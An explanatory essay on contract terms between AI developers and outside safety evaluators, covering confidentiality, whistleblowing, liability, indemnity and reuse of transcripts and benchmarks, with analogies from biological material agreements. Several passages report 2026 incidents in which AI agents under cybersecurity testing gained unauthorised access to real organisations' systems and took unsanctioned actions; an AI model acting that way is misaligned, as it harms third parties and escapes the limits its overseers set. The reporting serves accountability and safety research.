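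The connection with METR comes mainly from Korbak, who had been METR's technical point of contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang gave a different reason, saying OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had let her use the email for recruiting and that she had later asked its IT staff to disconnect it.

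Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models easy to monitor. In a joint letter reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

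In the letter, published on 8 October, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to The Information, a technology news site, about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They warned that such abrupt dismissals were making current employees afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving evaluators much less access.

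The dismissals could make employees less candid in interviews with evaluators, whichever side is right about what happened. OpenAI may be right, and a company can't let each employee decide which secrets to share with outsiders, even those who have signed a confidentiality agreement. But an employee who doesn't know which rule Korbak supposedly broke can't be sure of obeying it, and the safest response is to tell evaluators as little as possible. So far, the public evidence that the dismissals have had this effect is the testimony of three people with an obvious interest in the dispute.

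The worst outcome the letter warned of did not happen, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. But the same round of agreements limited which employees Apollo could speak to freely, and Mowshowitz notes that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. No public evidence shows that the dismissals led to those limits.

OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by giving employees written rules about what they may share with evaluators and whom to ask when unsure. In a contract, the developer could also promise not to punish employees for answering an evaluator's questions in good faith within those rules. If someone shared too much by mistake, the evaluator could return or delete the material.

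### Whom an evaluator may warn

An evaluator that discovers a danger will normally tell the developer's staff first, because they can fix it fastest. If they do nothing, it may want to go to the board, which Transluce's contract allows. Evaluators without such a right may be able to use OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which covers employees and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". The supplier form describes evaluators' work as services, so they appear to qualify. It is less clear whether Transluce does, because it accepts no payment and conducts its assessment partly for the public.

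The policy allows people to report weak safeguards or gaps in testing, anonymously if they wish. OpenAI's compliance team reviews each safety concern with relevant experts. The team can send the concern to senior leaders or to the Safety and Security Committee, or decide that the appropriate people have already considered it, so a warning sent this way reaches the board only if the team passes it on.

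The policy is surprisingly generous about warnings to governments. People it covers are always free to report concerns to an outside authority, such as Congress or California's attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate against anyone who does so in good faith. These terms are hard to reconcile with the confidentiality excerpts, which make an exception only for disclosures that the law requires. OpenAI could resolve the conflict by specifying in each evaluator's contract that the policy prevails. Otherwise, the evaluator would be relying on a policy that OpenAI can change. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive public commitment from a leading AI company, though xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies when it made that comparison.

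Statutes give firmer protection, but the best-known American one does not cover outside evaluators. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An early version of the bill also covered contractors, but the final law does not.

| Law or bill | Does it cover contractors? | Whom they may tell |
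|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | No, only employees in certain risk roles | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive (2019), extended to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Yes, including subcontractors, suppliers and people working under them | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
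| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US Senate bill introduced in May 2025 | Yes, if Congress passes it in that form | Federal officials, Congress, or people in the company |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | Yes, any individual | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence, about a suspected violation of law |

SB 53 also does not protect an employee who reports a danger to an outside evaluator in an interview. If an engineer at a Californian developer believes that a model poses a catastrophic danger, the law protects a report to the attorney general but not the same report to METR, even if the developer brought METR in to look for such dangers.

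The Defend Trade Secrets Act is the most useful of these laws for an American evaluator, because it covers individuals regardless of who employs them. But it gives immunity only from trade-secret claims, so a developer might still sue for breach of contract. The immunity also covers only reports of suspected violations of law, and a model can be dangerous without breaking any law. SB 53 lets members of the public, including evaluators, report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but it protects only employees from retaliation.

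Warning the public is the riskiest course for the evaluator. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to the media as misconduct. According to an appendix, public disclosure by people whom EU law protects may be lawful if an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. These conditions are sensible. It is usually better to tell an authority first, because evaluators make mistakes and a public description of an unrepaired flaw can help attackers.

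Sometimes, though, a particular outsider needs to know right away. During the July break-in, Hugging Face, like Olivieri's patients, could protect itself only if it knew about the danger. If an evaluator reasonably believes such an attack is under way, a contract could let it immediately alert the target and a named government body, giving only the details they need to stop the attack. For less urgent dangers, the evaluator could tell the government body first, then the public if nobody had acted within a fixed period.

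## Liability, indemnity and protection from legal action

An evaluator that obeys every confidentiality rule can still be sued, either by the developer for allegedly breaking the terms of use or by a third party whose computers were damaged in a test. The contract's liability terms determine which party pays. These terms get much less public attention than publication terms, but a single large claim could put a small nonprofit out of business.

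### How contracts divide losses

In a warranty disclaimer, the provider states that it promises nothing about the quality of what it supplies. If a cell line turns out to be contaminated, for example, a recipient who has wasted a year on it can't claim that the provider guaranteed its quality.

A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from the AI company Cohere that limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid or owed over the previous 12 months. Evaluators often get free access. Read literally, the clause would set the cap at zero for them, so neither the developer nor the evaluator could recover anything for the other's carelessness.

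An indemnity is a promise by one party to pay the other's losses from specified claims. If an evaluator has indemnified a developer and a third party sues the developer over the evaluator's test, the evaluator pays the damages and usually the developer's legal fees, even though it wasn't sued itself. Liability insurance covers losses only up to a limit, and it often excludes debts that the policyholder owes only because it agreed to pay them in a contract. An evaluator that signs a broad indemnity may take on a risk that its insurer won't cover.

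These clauses bind only the parties that sign them. If an AI agent damages a hospital's records, the hospital can sue the developer, the evaluator or both. The contract only affects how those two share the cost.

### The liability clause in the UBMTA

Non-profit institutions that exchange biological materials have a standard way of dividing losses, set out in two short paragraphs of NIH's *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995), known as the UBMTA. In the first, the recipient accepts that the material is experimental and "may have hazardous properties". The provider gives no warranties, not even that using the material won't infringe a patent.

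Under the second paragraph, the recipient takes on all liability for damages arising from its use, storage or disposal of the material, except where the law prohibits this. The provider is not liable to the recipient for any resulting loss, including claims that other people bring against the recipient. The exception is harm caused by the provider's gross negligence or wilful misconduct, as far as the law permits. Both paragraphs remain in force after the agreement ends, so returning the material doesn't end the recipient's responsibility for an accident.

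Gross negligence roughly means ignoring an obvious and serious danger, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. If a provider's technician carelessly mislabels a vial and ruins the recipient's experiment, the recipient bears the loss. If the provider knew that its stock carried a dangerous virus and shipped it without a warning, the recipient could probably recover its losses.

This arrangement is reasonable for a mouse strain or a cell line, because the recipient controls what happens in its own laboratory and the provider receives at most its preparation and shipping costs. The UBMTA also contains no indemnity, so the recipient is responsible for its own use but doesn't promise to pay the provider's legal bills. BioBricks Foundation's *The Open Material Transfer Agreement*, a template meant to make sharing easier, uses almost the same liability wording.

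The bargain works less well for AI models. A developer usually runs the model on its own servers during a test and may know far more than the evaluator about how the model has misbehaved before. This makes it harder to attribute any harm to the evaluator's use alone.

### Why public universities often can't sign indemnities

Companies that supply materials often ask for more protection than the UBMTA gives them. The Council on Governmental Relations advises universities to limit any indemnity to harm from their own actions and to exclude harm from the provider's negligence or unlawful conduct. It adds that state law may prevent state institutions from giving even this limited indemnity.

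When a public university can't agree to an indemnity, the usual reason is that an indemnity is an open-ended commitment to pay. Many American states restrict who can commit public money or waive the state's protection against lawsuits, and a university's contracts office generally can't do either. If an official signs an indemnity anyway, it may be void.

This stalls agreements because the official can't accept the clause in exchange for better terms elsewhere. The company's lawyer may need a superior's approval to drop it, and the scientist waits for the material in the meantime. The parties sometimes add the words "to the extent permitted by law", as the UBMTA does, although this may leave the company with a promise it can't enforce. They can also agree that each side will be responsible for its own negligence.

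Public universities ask companies for indemnities when the university is the provider. Florida State University's form for supplying materials to companies requires the company to defend and indemnify the university, except where the loss results directly from the university's negligence or legal wrongdoing. That exception is fairer than the UBMTA's because it makes the university pay for its ordinary mistakes as well as its worst ones.

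If an AI developer required every evaluator to sign an indemnity, it would exclude many public universities, however good their researchers were. The private nonprofits that could sign would often have less money to pay a claim.

### When the developer is the one who might sue

An evaluator with a contract has the developer's permission to test, which is a good defence against a charge of unauthorised access as long as the testing stays within the agreed scope. Researchers who test a public product usually have only the terms of use, which often forbid the tests they want to run. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Companies did not allow researchers to bypass the safeguards of systems such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats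 to American national security. Researchers who bypassed them anyway risked a ban or a lawsuit.

In July 2023, many of these companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. By the time of the brief, some paid for reports of security flaws, but few gave concrete protection to research on whether models behave safely. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise that good-faith research will not lead to legal action or the loss of an account.

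The researchers proposed that developers promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for research that follows published rules for disclosing flaws. People who look for flaws in ordinary software already have similar protections. Many software companies make such promises, the field has settled customs for reporting flaws, and the US Department of Justice offers legal safeguards. Together, these make a private lawsuit less likely, but they don't fully protect a researcher from one.

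Developers have reason to worry that anyone caught misusing a model will claim to have been doing research. They can reduce this risk by setting conditions in advance, such as requiring researchers to report flaws promptly and take no more of other people's data than the test needs. There is decent evidence that the lack of protection discourages research, but it is mostly indirect because it comes from the wording of policies and from researchers' fears and experiences. It also dates from February 2025 or earlier, and developers often revise their terms, so it doesn't show which of the seven developers have since adopted a safe harbour.

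METR has itself benefited from this kind of research. In May 2026, an independent security researcher told METR that outsiders could exploit a bug in its public transcript viewer to read unpublished data. METR took the faulty service offline and paid the researcher a bounty (METR, 2026). The attackers who probed METR's systems that month had missed the bug, but later attackers might have found it if the researcher had stayed silent for fear of a lawsuit.

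Evaluators of unreleased models can get similar protection from their contracts. The developer could authorise the planned tests in writing and promise not to treat good-faith mistakes as unauthorised access. But this promise binds only the developer, so if a test spreads to someone else's computers, a third party could still sue or a prosecutor could bring charges.

### Tests that reached real systems

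In the summer of 2026, several tests of AI models reached real systems outside the test environment. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests involved an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluator that Anthropic uses. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

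The earliest incident occurred in April, and neither company noticed the open connection until July. Anthropic wrote that precautions on either side could have prevented the incidents, and that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That statement concerned engineering practice, and a court would not necessarily treat it as an admission of legal fault.

Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said the companies had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. OpenAI reported a similar incident at Irregular, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for one of its own incidents, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. One evaluator could therefore face claims from three developers over the same kind of mistake. A liability cap in each contract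 would not limit the evaluator's total liability, so an evaluator with several clients has to compare the sum of its caps with its insurance.

*Incident Report* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but the code-sharing site GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had violated its terms.

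AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Other evaluators can learn from this admission, but an injured party's lawyer would probably quote it in a negligence case. Evaluators who fear uncapped claims may publish less candid reports on their own accidents, even when the developer does not object to the text.

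Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, points out that the people and organisations affected were not parties to the contracts between developers and evaluators. It lists breach of a platform's terms, unauthorised access and misrepresentation among the possible legal issues. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, argues that until regulation becomes stricter, tort law, under which people sue for harm, will be the main law governing the development of such models. The most general tort claim is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. A careless developer and a careless evaluator could both be liable. Carelessness alone would probably not make either of them criminally liable in Britain, where the basic hacking offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent.

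Under a California law quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" could plausibly cover an evaluator. The plaintiff would still have to prove the rest of the case.

So far the lawsuits have targeted developers. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face break-in. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). California's attorney general then sued OpenAI too (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). Developers are the obvious defendants because they built the models and have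 the most money. But a developer that loses such a case over an outside test may try to recover the cost from the evaluator under their contract.

### Who would pay under each clause

The liability clause between Anthropic and Irregular is not public, so outsiders cannot know how the two companies would share a claim. A hypothetical case shows how much the wording could matter. Suppose a test causes third parties to lose $1 million. A court finds the evaluator 60% at fault and the developer 40%, both through ordinary carelessness, and orders each to pay its own share. The table shows what each has paid after the contract's terms are applied, excluding legal fees.

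| Clause in the contract | Evaluator pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| No liability clause | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| UBMTA wording | At least $600,000 | At most $400,000 |
| Evaluator indemnifies developer, except for the developer's negligence | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Evaluator indemnifies developer, except for the developer's gross negligence | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| The same indemnity, capped at $100,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
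| Developer indemnifies evaluator for tests that follow an agreed plan | Nothing | $1,000,000 |

The UBMTA row is uncertain because the developer could argue that an evaluator who "assumes all liability" has agreed to cover the developer's share too. Adding the word "gross" to the exception costs the evaluator $400,000. The cap limits only what the evaluator owes the developer. The evaluator still owes the strangers $600,000, and only an indemnity from the developer or an insurance policy would cover that.

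In the Irregular incidents, the misunderstanding looks more like ordinary carelessness than gross negligence, although a court could take a harsher view of a connection that stayed open for months. If it was ordinary carelessness, a clause with a gross-negligence exception would put most of the cost on Irregular, even though Anthropic wrote the instructions and could have checked the connection. AISI would probably bear a larger share of any loss from its own test, since it chose to allow internet access. That could change if a developer knew its model was likely to act this way and didn't warn AISI. A contract could require developers to disclose such behaviour before testing, and release the evaluator from its duty to indemnify them if they don't. It should also name the person who checks the internet connection.

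### Stolen credits and exposed data

A leak or theft at the evaluator can cost the developer money without harming any third party. In METR's March 2026 incident, attackers used a stolen key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. The key was on a researcher's personal cloud server, which a software fault had left open to the public.

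METR has not said who bore the loss. A clause that made evaluators responsible for all misuse of their credentials would have let the developer bill METR $600,000, although running the models may have cost the developer much less than the list price. METR had made a mistake, but it explained that nobody could set a spending limit on keys like that one at the time. A limit of $50,000 would have prevented most of the loss. Usually only developers can build such limits into their systems, so it seems fair for them to bear losses above a limit they could have set.

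Leaked secrets are much harder to put a price on. The bug that the security researcher reported to METR in May had exposed some outputs from sensitive models, which METR had accidentally put in the database. If the attackers had read them, the developer might have claimed that rivals had learned something worth millions, and METR would have struggled to prove otherwise. Commercial contracts often exempt breaches of confidentiality from the liability cap. This can make the cap nearly useless, because a leak is one of the most likely ways for an evaluator to cause the developer a large loss. A separate, higher cap for leaks would give the developer some compensation and let the evaluator buy insurance for a known amount.

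### A small chance of a very large claim

In another invented example, a nonprofit has a budget of $400,000 for testing one model and has promised to indemnify the developer without a cap. There is a 2% chance that the test leads to a $25 million claim against the developer.

The average cost of the promise is 2% of $25 million, or $500,000, which is more than the project budget. An insurer that agreed with these odds would have to charge at least that much to cover the full risk. If the nonprofit ran ten such projects with independent risks, the chance of at least one claim would be about 18%.

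If liability were capped at the project budget, the nonprofit could owe the developer at most $400,000, and the average cost would fall to $8,000. The nonprofit could plausibly afford an insurance premium that covered that amount plus the insurer's expenses and profit.

The developer gives up less than the difference between these figures suggests. If the nonprofit has only $3 million, the developer could not collect the other $22 million, so an uncapped indemnity is worth at most $60,000 to it on average. By accepting the cap, the developer loses up to $52,000 of expected value, and the nonprofit no longer risks bankruptcy from the indemnity.

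### Why developers want indemnity

Even so, developers understandably ask for this protection, because their legal exposure is large and hard to predict. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus about legal claims over autonomous agents and about uncertainty over how far its contracts would protect it. A developer that provides free access, often with safeguards switched off at the evaluator's request, may reasonably object to also paying for the evaluator's mistakes.

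An indemnity also gives the evaluator a financial reason to be careful. This matters when the evaluator runs the test environment, because it can check a network connection more easily than anyone else. If the developer paid for all losses, it would have to supervise each test closely, which would make the evaluator less independent.

These arguments support making evaluators pay for harm they could have prevented, up to an amount they can afford. They don't support making evaluators pay for the developer's carelessness, or for dangerous model behaviour that the developer knew about but didn't disclose. They also don't justify an indemnity against the consequences of an accurate but unfavourable report. If such a report led investors to sue the developer, a broadly worded indemnity might let the developer recover its losses from the evaluator. A contract can prevent this by limiting the indemnity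 to physical damage, computer intrusions and leaks.

For the remaining risk, the developer could buy insurance that covers both parties and have the evaluator pay the first $50,000 of any claim arising from its own negligence. The evaluator would still have a reason to check its connections, and injured third parties would be more likely to get paid.

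## Reuse of models, data and test results

An evaluation produces test questions, transcripts, scores and sometimes an altered copy of the model. Reuse clauses determine who owns these and what each party may do with them. Biologists have argued over similar terms for decades. A purpose limit restricts the recipient to stated uses, such as non-commercial research, and a ban on onward sharing forbids it from passing material to anyone else. Other clauses cover who owns what the recipient makes and what it must return or destroy.

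### Who owns what grows from a cell line

NIH's UBMTA assigns ownership mainly by whether a material still contains what the provider sent. Suppose University A sends a line of tumour cells to a scientist at University B. The cells divide, and the scientist purifies a protein that they naturally make. The scientist also adds a gene to some of the cells to make them glow, and injects unaltered cells into a mouse to obtain an antibody that binds to them.

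| What B's scientist has | UBMTA category | Owner | May B pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cells that A sent | Original material | A | No, B refers requests to A |
| New cells grown from them | Progeny | A | No, B refers requests to A |
| The purified protein | Unmodified derivative | A | No, B refers requests to A |
| The glowing cells | Modification | B, but A still owns its cells within them | To non-profits for research and teaching; commercial transfers need A's consent |
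| The antibody | None of these | B | Yes, to anyone |

A company that wanted to sell the glowing cells might therefore need a licence from both universities. It would need only B's permission to sell the antibody, which contains nothing that A sent.

B may use A's cells only for teaching and academic research, and only in that scientist's laboratory. Company funding doesn't by itself make the research commercial. But screening a library of compounds counts as a commercial use, even if a university does it, so B would need to negotiate a licence with A first. When the research ends, A can tell B to return or destroy any remaining cells and protein. B can either destroy the glowing cells or keep them and stay bound by the agreement. It keeps the antibody without conditions.

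The UBMTA bans B from passing the cells along, but it requires A, if it has enough cells, to supply other scientists who want to replicate B's work, at least those at non-profits. The scientists pay A's costs. This arrangement lets A keep track of its material and prevents B from being the only laboratory that has it.

### Who keeps the transcripts

Most of these categories carry over to AI. The developer owns the model and every copy of it. If an evaluator trains the model further to test whether its safeguards can be removed, the altered version is a modification. It contains the developer's model, so the evaluator shouldn't be free to release it. The evaluator's test questions and scoring software contain no part of the model, so they belong to the evaluator.

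Ownership of transcripts is harder to settle. Under the UBMTA, a protein that the supplied cells make belongs to the provider, and a transcript is likewise something the model produced. But a transcript is also the evaluator's data, and the National Research Council's 2003 committee rejected terms that give the provider ownership of a recipient's data. In biology the two rules rarely conflict, because the protein is stored separately from the measurements, and the provider can have it destroyed without affecting the record of the experiment. An evaluator who deletes a transcript to remove the model's output also loses the experimental data.

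OpenAI's 2025 excerpts classify the outputs of its unreleased models as the company's confidential information. That restricts whom an evaluator may show transcripts to, but it doesn't settle how long the evaluator may keep them. Developers have good reason to want early deletion, because an evaluator can't expose files it has already deleted. METR, for example, accidentally left outputs from sensitive models in a database that outsiders could have read. But an evaluator that has deleted everything can't answer a critic who thinks it misread the results, or recheck old transcripts when a later incident suggests something new to look for.

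The developer could store the full set of transcripts for a fixed period, say three years, and let the evaluator return to it. The evaluator would keep a hash of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. Someone could use the hashes to check that the stored transcripts were the ones the evaluator had read, and the evaluator would have nothing sensitive to leak. A developer could still refuse to open the archive, so the contract would need to give the evaluator a right of access.

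### Reach-through rights

A reach-through right gives the provider a claim on what a recipient discovers by using the material, even if the discovery contains none of it. In the cell-line example, it would give University A a claim on the antibody. The UBMTA includes no such right, but companies often ask for one. Monsanto's claim to the first chance to negotiate a licence was a fairly mild version, since the parties still had to agree on a price.

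Some companies wanted an automatic exclusive licence. According to the National Research Council, Joan Leonard objected that "you can sell that particular horse only once". A project that needs tools from two companies can't promise each of them exclusive rights to the same invention. Candace Voelker of the University of California described a project that had stalled for this reason. The company that already held the rights agreed to share them, but the three other companies the university asked to join on those terms all refused.

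Leonard acknowledged that a small research-tool company with a single technology needs either a large payment at the start or a share of what comes later. Steve Holtzman of Millennium Pharmaceuticals argued more narrowly that a company needs a free licence to improvements so that a recipient can't block it from using its own technology. A non-exclusive licence meets that need and leaves the recipient free to license the improvements to others.

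DuPont asked for much more in the 1990s, when it controlled patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice. OncoMouse methods made mice prone to cancer, and Cre-lox let researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues. According to *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), DuPont's licence required annual progress reports on experiments, limited informal exchanges of mice between academics, and gave the company revenue from any commercial application that researchers developed with either technology. The 2003 committee listed periodic progress reports among the terms that providers of published materials should not impose.

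DuPont first asked universities to pay around $5,000 a year to use Cre-lox. They objected, so DuPont asked instead for reach-through rights, a claim on hypothetical future products, and several dozen institutions signed. A university would understandably prefer such a claim to a bill that year. But the Jackson Laboratory, the main supplier of research mice, refused to stock Cre-lox mice on those terms, so the clause also affected scientists who had no commercial plans.

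The NIH negotiated the reach-through claims away for academic research, in 1998 for Cre-lox and in 1999 for OncoMouse. The Public Health Service's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) allows free research use of OncoMouse technology but excludes any commercial purpose and any work for the direct benefit of a company. A non-profit that receives a mouse from the agency can't pass it on without DuPont's agreement. These limits end when the patents expire. CBS News reported complaints that DuPont's claims still prevented useful research.

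The agreements gave economists an unusually good way to measure how much the old terms had held back research. Murray and colleagues tracked citations to more than 2,000 papers that each introduced a new research mouse. The agreements covered about a tenth of these mice, and the rest, whose terms had not changed, served as a comparison group. After the agreements, annual citations to the affected papers rose 30% relative to the comparison group. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited the paper before rose 38%, while the 13% rise among those who had was not statistically significant. This suggests that the restrictions had mostly deterred newcomers.

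The agreements changed several things at once, including the price and the supply of mice, so not all of the 30% can be attributed to the change in reach-through rights. OncoMouse is closer to a clean test, because the Jackson Laboratory was already distributing those mice in defiance of DuPont's terms, and citations still rose 27%. Citations are an imperfect measure of use, but the direction is plausible and the effect grew over time. *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, found that looser terms did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice, which is evidence against the usual defence of strong terms, that nobody would invent new tools without them.

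AI developers probably won't want royalties on a safety test, but they may want to control the method. OpenAI's excerpts nearly give OpenAI that control by making any work that an evaluator creates with an unreleased model confidential. An evaluator that devises a better test for deception while working at OpenAI will want to run the same test at Anthropic and Google, because scores from different tests are hard to compare. Under Holtzman's narrower term, which would work here too, the evaluator would own the test and the developer would get a free licence to use it internally.

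### Seed that buyers could not study

A purpose limit can also stop research on products that anyone can buy. In February 2009, 24 corn insect scientists from public institutions in 17 American states complained to the Environmental Protection Agency about genetically modified seed. Buyers had to sign an agreement that prohibited research. The scientists wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions". They withheld their names from the public record because nearly all needed the seed companies' cooperation for their work.

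*Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* (Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues, 2010) reports that a university had to negotiate with each company for permission, and a scientist who found something unexpected had to ask again before following it up. A study comparing several companies' seed needed a separate agreement with each, and any company could withdraw its product if the comparison was going badly. The regulatory agency also disqualified many of the most experienced scientists from its expert panels because their agreements with companies counted as ties to industry.

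This is the complainants' account, but they were fair about the companies' motives. Seed companies had spent heavily on the technology and feared copying. They also faced campaigners who would have used a badly designed study against them. Neither concern required a ban on all research, and the companies more or less conceded this within months. In June 2009 the American Seed Trade Association brought the two sides together in Ames, Iowa, and drafted a set of principles, which its executive committee approved in September.

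The principles recommended that companies let public scientists compare yields, test how well products worked, and study effects on pests and the environment. They did not cover breeding from the seed, reverse engineering the patented traits or trying to improve them. Companies would carry out the principles through multi-year agreements with whole institutions, so that individual scientists would no longer have to ask permission.

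The association couldn't force its members to comply with the settlement, and a single company that stayed out could prevent a comparison of all the products on the market. The settlement's wording was also loose. Scientists who study resistance need to breed insects that survive the toxin in the crop. Two major companies said informally that the principles allowed this, but two others read them as not including it. The companies also kept the tag on the bag. In May 2010 researchers were still complaining that firms resisted independent analysis, according to Resilience's *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (2010).

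AI developers impose a similar purpose limit. OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, have long prohibited customers from using a model's output to build competing models. The rule makes commercial sense because a rival can train a much cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one. But safety researchers also train models on other models' output. They might use transcripts of a model deceiving its users to train a small detector, or deliberately train a deceptive model in order to study it. A detector probably doesn't compete with a general-purpose assistant, but the developer may also sell safety tools, so a cautious university lawyer may advise against taking the risk.

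The dispute over resistant insects suggests that good intentions and broad wording are not enough. A contract could keep the ban on copying a model's general abilities but list permitted work, including detectors, deliberately flawed models for study, and comparisons with other companies' models. For comparisons, it should prevent a developer from withdrawing after seeing the results. METR's exercise with four companies in early 2026 apparently let any of them withdraw without saying so, the same weakness the seed scientists complained about.

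### Sharing patient data within a closed group

Users of patient databases such as MIMIC promise not to identify anyone in the data. This promise is a good example of a purpose limit because it rules out one harmful act and hardly restricts what researchers may study or conclude. An AI evaluator could make the same promise about people who appear in transcripts, and could also promise not to use a model's outputs to work out its size or design unless the evaluation required it.

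A contract can limit onward sharing without confining data to one team. KEI (2025), an advocacy group concerned with patents and access to medicines, has collected clauses from about twenty agreements and policies on sharing research data and materials. One clause comes from the 2003 licence of the International HapMap Project, which mapped common genetic differences between people. Users could disclose data only to people who had confirmed in writing that they had accepted the same licence. They could not print individual genotypes in a paper, but they could publish their conclusions and give the underlying genotypes to any other licensee who wanted to check them.

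The project imposed the licence to stop users from patenting the data, not to protect privacy or security, and the restrictions made the results somewhat harder to distribute. It later dropped the registration requirement. Still, the clause is a good template for AI transcripts that are too sensitive to publish. If METR and Apollo Research had both signed a developer's confidentiality terms, each could show the other the evidence for a finding without the developer's approval. The developer would know in advance who belonged to the group, and would give up only the power to decide, for each finding, whether anyone could check it.

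In some databases, researchers share the data they produce with the provider. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health data from 500,000 people, lets researchers own the datasets they create from its resource but requires them to submit those datasets within six months of publication or twelve months of finishing the project (Nielsen, Bubela and colleagues (2018), in *Provenance and risk in transfer of biological materials*). Later users can then build on the work. An archive of evaluators' tests and results could use the same deadlines, preferably with someone other than a developer in charge.

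The NIH has applied such limits to AI models trained on restricted data. In a 2025 notice on controlled-access human genomic data, it told researchers not to share generative models trained on the data or keep them after the project ended. A generative model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them later, so deleting the original files may not remove every copy. In UBMTA terms, the NIH treated the trained model more like the glowing cells than the antibody, as something that may still contain what the provider supplied.

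The NIH restricts what comes out of a model, but not what researchers learn. For example, KEI quotes the 2025 agreement for The Cancer Genome Atlas, a cancer database, which lets users develop commercial products from the knowledge they gain. The same problem arises on a smaller scale when an evaluator trains a detector on a developer's confidential transcripts. Requiring the evaluator to destroy the detector would be excessive if the detector only labels text as honest or deceptive, since such a model reveals far less than one that writes text. The parties could instead test whether the detector leaks confidential material before deciding whether to destroy it.

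### FrontierMath and training on the test

The same problem arises in reverse when a developer obtains an evaluator's tests. The developer can't easily remove the answers from a model that has learned them, even if it deletes the file of questions. The best-documented dispute over who may use a test concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI.

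Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the main terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

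Epoch asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch then disclosed the partnership but not OpenAI's ownership or access. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about the arrangement. When the details emerged in January 2025, critics accused OpenAI of having an unfair advantage on a test it had used to promote o3. Meyer (2025) called the episode a scandal in the Fortune article *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*.

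The contract only partly explains Epoch's silence, since Epoch acknowledged that it could have told contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work without naming OpenAI. In a statement that appears in the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that Epoch should have made openness with contributors a condition of the deal. The statement also disclosed that OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. OpenAI staff denied training on them. Their denial may well be true, but outsiders had no written term to cite and, until Epoch finished the set of 50, no independent way to check.

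Epoch has since become much more open. Its benchmark page now states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict of interest statement. In June 2026 Epoch released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The benchmark now has 338 problems, of which twelve are public. Outsiders might have caught some of the errors sooner if they could have read the private problems, but publishing those problems would also have put them in every developer's training data.

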